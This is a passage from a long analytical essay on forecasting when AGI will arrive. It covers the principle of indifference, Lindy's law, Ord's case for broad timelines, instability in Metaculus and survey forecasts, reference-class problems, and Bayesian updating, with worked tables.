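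He answers that the argument proves too much. He asks about a forecast with a median 50,000 years away, which someone might reach by noting that humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and expecting them to take about as long again. Humbali agrees that this forecast has more entropy than his own and calls it a little too unconfident. But a median that distant implies a roughly 99% chance that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years (98% under Lindy's law). Humbali has to admit that anyone who announced such a figure would sound overconfident.

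Humbali then claims that a forecast spread over the next century, with a median about 30 years away, is as uncertain as a forecast can realistically be. He says a wider spread would imply that AGI probably won't come within 30 years, and a narrower one that it probably will, and he calls both overconfident. He argues that everyone else should fall back on his forecast as the "base rate" to the extent that they doubt their own. Yudkowsky sees Humbali's forecast as one more guess, based on reasoning he has already rejected. He pushes his own dates back slightly because events tend to take longer than he expects, but not towards 2050 in particular.

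The example shows that a very spread-out forecast can still imply extreme confidence about the near future. It does not show that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky declines to name a year. Humbali's argument is also easier to rebut than Benson-Tilsen's, which does not appeal to entropy. Benson-Tilsen could correctly reply that almost any reasonable spread has a later median than Demski's, which was about 2030. But he gave less than a 4% chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030, while someone who gave every year of the next century an equal chance would have said 5%. His lower figure therefore seems to depend on his belief that important ideas are missing, and not on ignorance alone.

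### Why indifference gives no unique answer

Humbali misapplies the principle of indifference, an old mistake in probability theory. The principle holds that if nothing favours one possibility over another, they should have equal probabilities. It works well for a shuffled pack of cards, because swapping the names of any two cards would leave us just as ignorant as before. Responding to the Humbali exchange in *davidad's shortform*, davidad points out that years are different, because relabelling them in reverse order would change the forecaster's situation.

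The principle also gives different answers depending on which quantity one applies it to. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will arrive within 100 years but knows nothing else. They could spread the probability evenly over the wait, or over the logarithm of the wait, which treats every order of magnitude alike, as in one derivation of Lindy's law. They could also assume that researchers complete some fixed share of the remaining work each year, with every share from 1% to 100% equally likely.

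| Quantity spread evenly | Chance within *t* years | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, 0 to 100 years | *t*/100 | 2% | 10% | 50 years |
| Logarithm of the wait, 1 to 100 years | ln *t* / ln 100 | 15% | 50% | 10 years |
| Share of the work done per year, 1% to 100% | (1 − 1/*t*) / 0.99 | 51% | 91% | 2 years |

Each row is neutral about some quantity, yet the chance of AGI within ten years ranges from 10% to 91%. A forecaster who adopts the top row because it looks the most modest is making the strong claim that AGI is no more likely to arrive in the next ten years than in the ten years from 2107.

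The ten-year chance also depends on the limits chosen. If the longest possible wait is 1,000 years instead of 100, the chance falls to 1% for the even spread over years and to 33% for the logarithmic one. The logarithmic spread is also sensitive to the shortest possible wait. Lowering that minimum from a year to a tenth of a year, while keeping the upper limit at 100 years, raises the ten-year chance from 50% to 67%.

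Maximum entropy doesn't escape the problem. As davidad explains, one can define the entropy of a continuous distribution only relative to a base measure, which specifies what counts as an even spread. If the forecast has density *p*(*t*) and the base measure has density *m*(*t*), the entropy is

−∫ *p*(*t*) ln(*p*(*t*)/*m*(*t*)) d*t*

If there are no other constraints and *m* itself adds up to one, the distribution with the most entropy is *m*. Someone who starts with an even spread over years, or over their logarithms, therefore gets the same spread back. Maximising entropy is modest only to the extent that the base measure is reasonable. As an example of an unreasonable one, davidad considers an even spread over about 1.8 × 10^308 years, a limit taken from a standard format for storing numbers on computers. Its probabilities add up to one, but it gives AGI in the next trillion years a probability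 of almost zero.

Losing confidence in a forecast should move someone towards whatever they would have believed without the evidence they now doubt. This usually means expecting AI later if they would otherwise believe the top row of the table, and earlier if they would otherwise believe the bottom row.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that most people should respond to their ignorance about when AI will arrive by considering a broad range of dates, rather than by expecting it early or late. He forecasts the arrival of AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will take between three and 100 years.

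Ord's forecast is about as wide as forecasts get, yet its median is only 12 years away. The lower end of its interval is a quarter of the median wait, and the upper end is about eight times as long as the median. The forecast is therefore much closer to an even spread over the logarithm of the wait than to an even spread over years, although Ord does not derive it from either.

Ord's main reason for a broad forecast is that experts disagree. Someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right, when they will be right about half the time. Many of these people also come from other fields and rely on evidence that no individual can judge well. Ord adds that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord discusses, the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually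 all cognitive tasks is 2028, but the chance of it arriving by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" summarizes this better than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

The argument from disagreement depends on whose disagreement counts. Humbali wants Yudkowsky to defer to the people Humbali spends time with and finds credible, and Yudkowsky asks why he shouldn't defer to everyone on Earth instead. Ord makes a much better case because he draws on several groups with very different views, but anyone who follows his advice still has to decide how much weight to give the academics, the professional forecasters and the staff of AI companies.

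Ord's forecast may also be wide partly because its target is broad. He gives three examples of the kind of change he is forecasting: AI that could take over the world, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Broad Timelines* thinks these could happen years apart and would make a separate forecast for each.

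### What a broad forecast implies for planning

Ord warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick a convenient date. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because that is also plausible. Waiting for the uncertainty to resolve is no better, since it probably won't until it is too late to do much. He therefore wants governments and academics to prepare more for AI arriving early, when they would be least ready.

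Ord is less sure that people who already work on AI risk need this advice, because they may be neglecting late arrival. By 2035 the leading companies, the technology and the governments could all be different. Export controls meant to keep advanced chips from China could have backfired by giving it 13 years to build its own industry. Ord also defends projects that take a long time to produce results, such as founding a research field. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and that there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no risk of being too late.

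One critic agrees with much of this but thinks most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because their work would make more difference if AI comes early. Fewer people are working on the problem now, the situation is easier to plan for because less will have changed, and an early arrival is probably more dangerous. The critic also expects work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late dates would be if AI comes early. Ord partly agrees, saying that the present neglect of AI safety can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

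Two people who both have broad timelines can still choose different careers, because they may give different probabilities to AI arriving early. Suppose one project is useful only if AI takes more than five years, and a quicker one is useful either way. With Ord's one-in-five chance of an early arrival, the slow project is the better choice if its benefit would be more than 1.25 times as large. The critic gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years (an earlier milestone than Ord's), and at that probability the benefit has to be more than twice as large. If work also matters three times as much when AI arrives early, these thresholds rise to 1.75 and four times.

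### How wide and unstable published forecasts are

Forecasters have revised their predictions by large amounts in both directions. Anthony (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus when the first "weakly general" AI system would appear. The Decoder reported that the crowd's forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed without such a system, and by late July the forecast was September 2027.

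The forecast for a more demanding question on the same site, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Barnett 2020), has also moved quickly. In late October 2025 the crowd's estimate was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. Nine months later the estimate was November 2030, and the range had shrunk by almost half, to between March 2028 and October 2036.

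Individual forecasters have been no steadier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* covers a group of well-known forecasters, who mostly moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the group who revised a forecast made it earlier.

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates, and the dates depend heavily on the question. Changing the milestone from every task to full automation of labour adds 69 years, and Sarma and colleagues report that even rewording the same milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Both survey dates also moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023. The table compares these revisions with the one on Metaculus.

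| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median | Fall in the remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI, Metaculus | June 2033 (made in October 2025) | November 2030 (made in July 2026) | 7.6 to 4.3 years, or 44% |
| Every task, researcher survey | 2060 (made in 2022) | 2047 (made in 2023) | 38 to 24 years, or 37% |
| Full automation of labour, researcher survey | 2164 (made in 2022) | 2116 (made in 2023) | 142 to 93 years, or 35% |

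The date for full automation moved by 48 years and the date for every task by 13, but the two revisions were almost the same as a proportion of the wait. If forecasters' errors also grow in proportion to the wait, a forecast of 100 years should have a much wider range in years than a forecast of ten. This is a modest empirical reason to prefer the logarithmic scale, and the principle of indifference could not give us one.

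Forecasters who agree with short-timeline predictions about the next few years can still expect AGI late. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel when AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2028. But for the panel's demanding definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, the experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, even assuming that it arrives this century. The experts therefore expect about 20 years between AI that can do a full day's programming and AI that can do the rest of office work. They have to judge how far apart the two are, and most of their disagreement with people who expect AGI by the early 2030s is about the length of that gap.

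### Mixing a soon, a middle and a late default

A forecaster who cannot choose between defaults can take a weighted average of them. Participants in a 2020 online discussion, *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*, averaged their forecasts, weighted by readers' votes, and got a median of June 2047. Ord thinks a mix of the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable option.

Suppose there are three defaults, each with a constant yearly chance of AGI: 20% for the soon default, 5% for the middle one and 1% for the late one. Their chances of AGI within ten years are 89%, 40% and 10%. The table shows three weighted mixtures of these defaults, starting in December 2026, and uses Bayes's theorem to update the weights for the case where AGI has not arrived five years later. The update multiplies each weight by the probability of five years without AGI under its default (33%, 77% and 95%),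 then rescales the weights so they sum to 100%.

| Weights (soon / middle / late) | Median | Ten-year chance in 2026 | Weights in 2031 | Ten-year chance in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 2032 | 67% | 38 / 44 / 18 | 53% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 2038 | 46% | 16 / 38 / 46 | 34% |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 2058 | 27% | 4 / 28 / 68 | 21% |

All three forecasters have broad timelines because each gives some weight to every default, but their medians are still up to 26 years apart. Five years without AGI moves all three forecasts in the same direction, but the gap between the highest and lowest chances of AGI within ten years only narrows from 40 percentage points to 32.

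They would learn faster if the soon default made a sharper prediction. If it gave a 95% chance of AGI within five years, as someone who trusted an extrapolated curve might, its weight in the first mixture would fall from 60% to 8% by 2031 if AGI had not arrived. A default that allows for long delays loses much less weight when they happen.

Demski's forecast in his dialogue with Benson-Tilsen was a mixture of this kind. In his shorter scenario, current methods need only time and refinement, and in the longer one they lack something important. He expected the yearly chance of superhuman AI to drop sharply if it had not arrived by 2030, partly because the delay would be evidence for the longer scenario. He also thought investment in computing could not keep growing exponentially beyond then, which would slow progress in either scenario. The table shows only the first effect, because each default's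 yearly chance stays the same.

Equal weights bring back the problem with indifference, because the result depends on how the defaults are divided. Suppose the late default is split in two, with the record of failed attempts counted separately from the expectation of hidden obstacles. With four equal weights, half the total would go to late defaults, and the ten-year chance would fall from 46% to 37%. Splitting the soon default instead, into the extended curve and the feedback loop of AI research, would raise the chance from 46% to 57%.

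## Does calling one default correct beg the question?

Mixing several defaults lets a forecaster avoid choosing between them. But many people in the debate think one default is correct and that anyone who departs from it has to justify doing so. They disagree about which one. If each side chose its default because it already believed the conclusion that default supports, calling it the default gives no further reason to accept that conclusion.

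### Who has claimed the default

Karnofsky wrote his 2021 essay on the burden of proof partly to examine his first reaction to forecasts of transformative AI this century, which had struck him as too wild to accept without very good arguments. He supposed that such a reaction usually comes from a simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. He then looked for simple views that might count against his claims about AI and turned them into priors.

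The least favourable of these priors is based on the number of centuries. Karnofsky gave a 15 to 30% chance that this is the "most important century", in one sense or another. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If their future is as long as their past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation could last for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky replied that this century is visibly unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He also thought it reasonable to expect people to launch a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, which would give each of those centuries a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

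One way to measure a burden of proof is by how many times more probable the evidence must be if the claim is true than if it is false. This factor equals the final odds divided by the starting odds. The table calculates it for Karnofsky's figures, using Davidson's estimates as the starting points for AGI.

| Claim | Starting probability | Karnofsky's probability | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
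| Most important century, out of billions of years | 1 in 10 million | 15% | 1.8 million |
| Most important century, out of the next 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 180 |
| AGI by 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| AGI by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| AGI by 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

The heavy burdens apply to a claim about the whole future of humanity. The burdens for the arrival of AGI are light, which supports Karnofsky's conclusion that well-researched forecasts don't face an enormous burden. He admitted that the steady growth of the world economy made him sceptical of dates before 2036. Someone who now starts from Davidson's later figure of 4.6% by 2036 and wants to reach 50% needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 21. That is much more than Karnofsky needed in 2021, but five more years of AI progress have also provided much more evidence.

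In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the burden on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level. If they have a model of AI progress, he asks whether they have worked out the growth of data centres and algorithms, and where they think existing models go wrong. If they don't, he asks why they don't use Lindy's law.

These are fair questions, but Lindy's law only weakly supports Alexander's case. Suppose the trend would reach the alarming level in five more years. By his own rule, there is a 42% chance that it ends first, so evidence favouring an early end by a factor of only 1.4 would make the two outcomes equally likely. If the level were two years away, the required factor would be 3.5.

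On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor present their own view as the default. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as a tool that will change society over decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they present this view as a "historically grounded default" and "a very weak claim", since they only ask people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

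Their default is about the effects of AI and gives no date for AGI. In the guide, they say they expect slow change even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI. In July 2026, Narayanan said that people should take this possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than capabilities do.

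In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, take the most explicit position on who bears the burden of proof. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", and place the heavier burden on the transformationalists. In their view, transformationalists must defend three claims: that intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially.

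This list suits some transformationalists much better than others. It fits the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who traces exponential growth from the Big Bang to a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s. But a forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2040 doesn't need to assume a law of history, and AGI could arrive by then even if progress is slower than exponential. Fisher and Severini accept that the case is easier to make in a weaker, probabilistic form. Sceptics who withhold belief make no claim, but those who give AGI a 5% chance by 2050 also take on a burden, because that is as definite as a forecast of 50%.

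### What makes a default circular

A default begs the question when someone chooses its reference class, clock or unit because of the view under dispute. Depending on assumptions doesn't make it circular, since every forecast does that. The test is to set the disputed view aside and see whether any reason for the choice remains. If someone dates the AI trend from 2019 only because they think scaling will lead to AGI, no reason remains. If they chose 2019 because METR's measurements start then, they have an independent reason, though perhaps not a very good one. Their motives don't matter, since people can prefer an answer and still have sound reasons for it.

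The practical harm is that people count the same belief twice. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that present methods lead to AGI and chooses a clock because of it. If they then treat the clock's forecast as new evidence that favours their view by two to one, their probability rises to 82%, even though they have learned nothing new.

In their 2025 dialogue, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski each suspected the other of something like this. Benson-Tilsen thought that people who expect AGI soon leave out a premise. They see AI performing many new tasks and conclude that current research will soon produce systems that also succeed at truly novel ones. They may be assuming that AI's successes have been getting more novel and will keep doing so. Benson-Tilsen asked what justifies this induction and said that "obviously" was not an answer.

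Demski had started with a simple version of the induction. In 2018, GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil, and later models reached middle-school, high-school and then university level. By March 2024, Claude 3 Opus was at about the level of a graduate student in every subject. Demski thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models had learned mostly from human writing. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

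Later Demski challenged Benson-Tilsen in return. He asked which reference class supported the view that most researchers never have an idea of the kind AGI still needs, and why it excluded existing AI progress. He suspected that this question was "equivalent to the whole subject of our debate". He could see why someone might exclude that progress, since nobody expects advances in linguistics to solve old problems in physics. But he thought this would become much more plausible if linguists got excited about physics and started trying hard to make progress in it.

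Both challenges are fair. Whether the curve is evidence that AGI is near depends on whether the recent gains are progress towards AGI or towards something else. Neither man can settle this by naming a reference class, because the choice of class depends on the answer.

Demski also suggested features that could help people choose a default without assuming the answer. Progress in an area tends to be easier when people have not yet put much effort into optimising it, when related technologies are improving, and when researchers can quickly see whether an idea works. In his experience, an ordinary algorithm can become 10 or 100 times faster if someone works on it, while he imagines that rocket engines are harder to improve. Benson-Tilsen could accept these features in advance and still disagree about how far AGI research has them. In his view, researchers may get quick feedback on everything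 except the abilities that matter most.

Demski's forecasts show how much the choice can matter. His median estimate of the time until superintelligence was decades when he had mostly been talking with Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years when he had been talking with Kokotajlo.

### The reference class problem and Goodman's riddle

Philosophers have long known that a single event belongs to many classes with different records. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that this causes trouble for all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. He proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. The chance of AGI by 2040 given the record of general-purpose technologies is then a separate quantity from the chance given the record of software, and the two can differ. This removes the contradiction,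 but anyone making a plan must still decide which figure to use.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. An insurer can follow this advice by looking up statistics for smokers of a given age. For AGI, the narrow classes have few or no members, and the wide ones include cases that may not be comparable.

The problem affects even descriptions of the present, as a disagreement about doctors shows. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples was a hospital tool that missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that hospitals are among the most cautious users, and that individual doctors bypassed them. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for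 clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide in AI as Normal Technology cites a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The measured speed of adoption therefore depends on whether one counts hospitals or doctors, and on which uses one includes.

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) describes a related problem. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules predict different colours for emeralds first examined after the date, so observations alone do not show which pattern to extend.

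The obvious reply is that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that whether a definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green".

AI forecasters face a less artificial version of this problem because they measure progress in different units. Suppose time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months while effective computing power has doubled 4.6 times a year. Progress has then been steady both per year and per doubling of effective computing power. If the growth of effective computing power now slows to 1.9 doublings a year, as in the more severe slowdown described earlier, the two trends give different forecasts. Over three years, extending the trend per year gives ten doublings of the horizon, or about a thousandfold increase. Extending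 the trend per doubling of effective computing power gives about four doublings of the horizon, or a 17-fold increase. Each forecaster can say that the trend will continue and that the other is predicting a change in it.

Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have often used in successful predictions, which he called "entrenched". This rules out "grue", but it doesn't help much with AI, since both calendar time and computing power have a long history in forecasts of technology. To choose between them, a forecaster has to know what drives progress.

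People who expect a bend have the same difficulty. Fisher and Severini discuss Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who has fitted S-curves to many trends. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92% and is still rising. An S-curve is a reasonable choice for a percentage, which can't exceed 100, but Fisher and Severini object to using it for the whole history of technology, where the analyst has to assume the ceiling that the curve is supposed to explain.

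### Presumptions and probabilities

A presumption is a rule about what to accept until someone makes a good enough case against it. In *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828), Richard Whately warned against confusing a presumption with a probability. Courts presume that a defendant is innocent, so they must acquit if the prosecution fails to prove its case. This doesn't mean that most people who stand trial are innocent.

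A presumption can reasonably depend on how much harm a mistake would do, but a probability should not. Suppose a safety measure would certainly prevent a loss if AGI arrived within five years, and would be wasted otherwise. If the loss is 100 times the cost of the measure, a 1% chance of AGI is enough to justify it. If the loss is only twice the cost, the chance has to be at least 50%. Two people who both give AGI a 10% chance could place the burden of proof on opposite sides because they disagree about how large the loss would be relative to the cost.

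Some claims about the burden of proof are about policy in this sense. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on harm that has already occurred. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a similar argument from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who opposed a California AI bill because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. That may be a good reason to vote against a law, but it doesn't help estimate when more capable systems will arrive.

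Fisher and Severini also have a practical reason for stressing the burden on transformationalists. If companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, and may bring it about by doing so. That is a good reason to demand strong arguments before accepting the belief, but not to expect AGI later, because the race they describe would make an early arrival more likely.

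### Whether some defaults have better support

Choosing a reference class doesn't always beg the question. An insurer can fairly use past house fires to set premiums because its predictions have been accurate, it applies the same method to every customer, and it can explain its choice of class before anyone knows whose house will burn. A default for AI likewise deserves more trust if it has been accurate in comparable cases, is applied equally to both sides, and rests on reasons an opponent could accept before seeing the result.

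**Lindy's law** has a good record for large groups of plays and political leaders, but nobody has tested it on a representative set of technological trends. Alexander's examples of plateaus predicted too early are hand-picked, so they don't fill this gap. He also applies the rule somewhat unevenly. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he expects the growing number of researchers to produce breakthroughs faster than Lindy's law predicts. He doesn't similarly adjust the expected life of the present trend, although rapid growth in people and money may be hard to sustain. An opponent could accept the formula in advance, but would have little reason to accept 2019 as the start of the trend.

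For Laplace's rule of succession, a 1956 start date is easier to defend to both sides, because the researchers at Dartmouth said what they were trying to do. The chance of success on the first attempt is much harder to agree on. There is also little evidence that the rule is accurate. At the end of 2025, the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 years, and the rule gave it a 0.6% chance of being settled in 2026. One surprise among many old conjectures is weak evidence against the rule, but AI settled several famous problems within a few months, which suggests that the chance of success had risen sharply. A sceptic who applies the rule evenly should also use it to estimate the chance that AI progress ends permanently, since that has never happened either.

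The rule of extending the curve has the best record. Farmer and Lafond tested a version of it on 53 technologies, and recent AI forecasts have more often been too low than too high. The record is strongest over short periods. Fisher and Severini recall a long-range forecast from 1909, in which the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

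Applying the default evenly means extending unfavourable trends too. Fisher and Severini cite evidence that research productivity in the wider economy halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. Davidson's estimate of 11% annual growth in AI research would more than offset this decline, if the same decline applied to AI.

An opponent can accept the next few points on a measured curve without accepting that the curve leads to AGI. Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten, where he expects that if scaling stalls, companies will spend a few months trying ideas they already have and then continue at the old rate. This assumes that one of those ideas will work, which Benson-Tilsen would dispute.

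The record clearly supports adding time to an ordinary project plan, but recent AI forecasts have predicted dates that were too late at least as often as too early. Someone who allows for unforeseen obstacles should also allow for unforeseen shortcuts. Most opponents would accept in advance that surprises will happen, but they would not accept any particular length of delay.

One advantage of models with a term for the unknown is that the modellers publish their assumptions and anyone can compare later versions with earlier ones. But an opponent could agree to use a model such as *Timelines Forecast* and still reject its figure for unknown unknowns, which could only add time to the forecast.

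Nearly everyone can accept that forecasts of AGI have been unstable. This supports a wide distribution over arrival dates but doesn't show where to put the median. A forecaster who argues that an opponent's distribution should be wider because experts disagree should widen their own for the same reason.

The default of treating AI as a normal technology has relevant precedents, since electricity and computers took decades to change how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also made predictions that people can check, such as that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Their opponents don't accept the comparison beyond ordinary tools. AI Futures Project points out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, whereas teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long delay may be because AI learned inefficiently. It sees no reason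 to assume that AI can't become more efficient. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. They also find that both sides have grown more certain as new evidence about AI adoption comes in.

By these checks, extending the curve is the best-supported default for predicting measured progress over the next few years. No rule is as well supported for predicting the date of AGI, because every method of estimating that date includes a step that one side has good reason to reject.

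### Seven years of progress and seventy years of failure

If someone thinks AGI is five more years along the present trend, the chance of getting there is 58% when estimated from the years of progress since 2019, as described earlier, and 6.6% when estimated from the years of failure since 1956.

They can both be right if the trend probably doesn't lead to AGI that soon. Leaving aside other routes to AGI, the chance of success within five years is the chance that the trend lasts that long, multiplied by the chance that five more years of it would be enough:

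6.6% = 58% × 11%

Anyone who accepts both figures must therefore accept an 11% chance that five more years of progress would be enough for AGI. Someone who puts this chance at 60% should give AGI a 35% chance within five years and reject the failure clock's figure. If the trend began in 2024, it would have only a 29% chance of lasting five more years, and the two clocks would agree if the chance that this would be enough were 23%.

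The history of AI shows why this link matters. In 1963, seven years after the Dartmouth workshop, a researcher could have used Lindy's law to give early AI progress a 58% chance of lasting five more years. By the usual dating, that progress lasted until 1974. The trend forecast would have been reasonable, but anyone who expected five more years of progress to produce AGI would have been wrong.

The failure clock has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out how close each attempt came. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a probability should take account of all the evidence a person has, and neither clock does that alone. It begs the question to choose the failure clock because one doubts that the trend leads to AGI, or the progress clock because one believes it does. Multiplying the two chances at least makes people state that belief as a number, which others can dispute.

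### Whether only specific evidence counts

Some critics would give up on defaults. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, calls estimating the probability of AGI risk "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate the estimates. Fisher and Severini describe other "strong skeptics" who reject long-range forecasts of technology. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years. On this view, people should study what AI systems can do, how companies use them and what is holding them back, without claiming to know the odds of AGI.

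This position is attractive because the various rules fail. A bad prior can also do harm if people mistake it for a finding. And the lack of calibration may be permanent, since Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that people may not know whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards.

But specific evidence doesn't produce a probability without a prior. Suppose everyone agrees that a new result is ten times more likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't. Someone who had put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% should now put it at 9%. Someone who started at 10% should move to 53%, and someone who started at 50% should move to 91%. A person who refuses to name a starting point can still report the factor of ten, but can't say how likely AGI is by 2036.

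Critics of defaults also tend to rely on one. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to quantify probabilities but aim to describe the median outcome. Calling an outcome the median implies that faster and slower change are about equally likely, which is a claim about probability.

Enough evidence could make the choice of prior unimportant. Evidence with a combined Bayes factor of 1,000 would raise a prior of 1% to 91% and a prior of 50% to 99.9%. The evidence about AGI has not had this effect, partly because the two sides disagree about what it favours. The pieces of evidence also overlap. If ten benchmark scores rise because of the same new training method, multiplying ten separate factors would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

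A forecaster can still try several priors to test whether a conclusion depends on the choice. Suppose the evidence is 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. A prior of 5% then becomes 51%, and a prior of 20% becomes 83%, so a forecaster starting from either would think AGI more likely than not by that date. With a prior of 1%, the result is only 17%.
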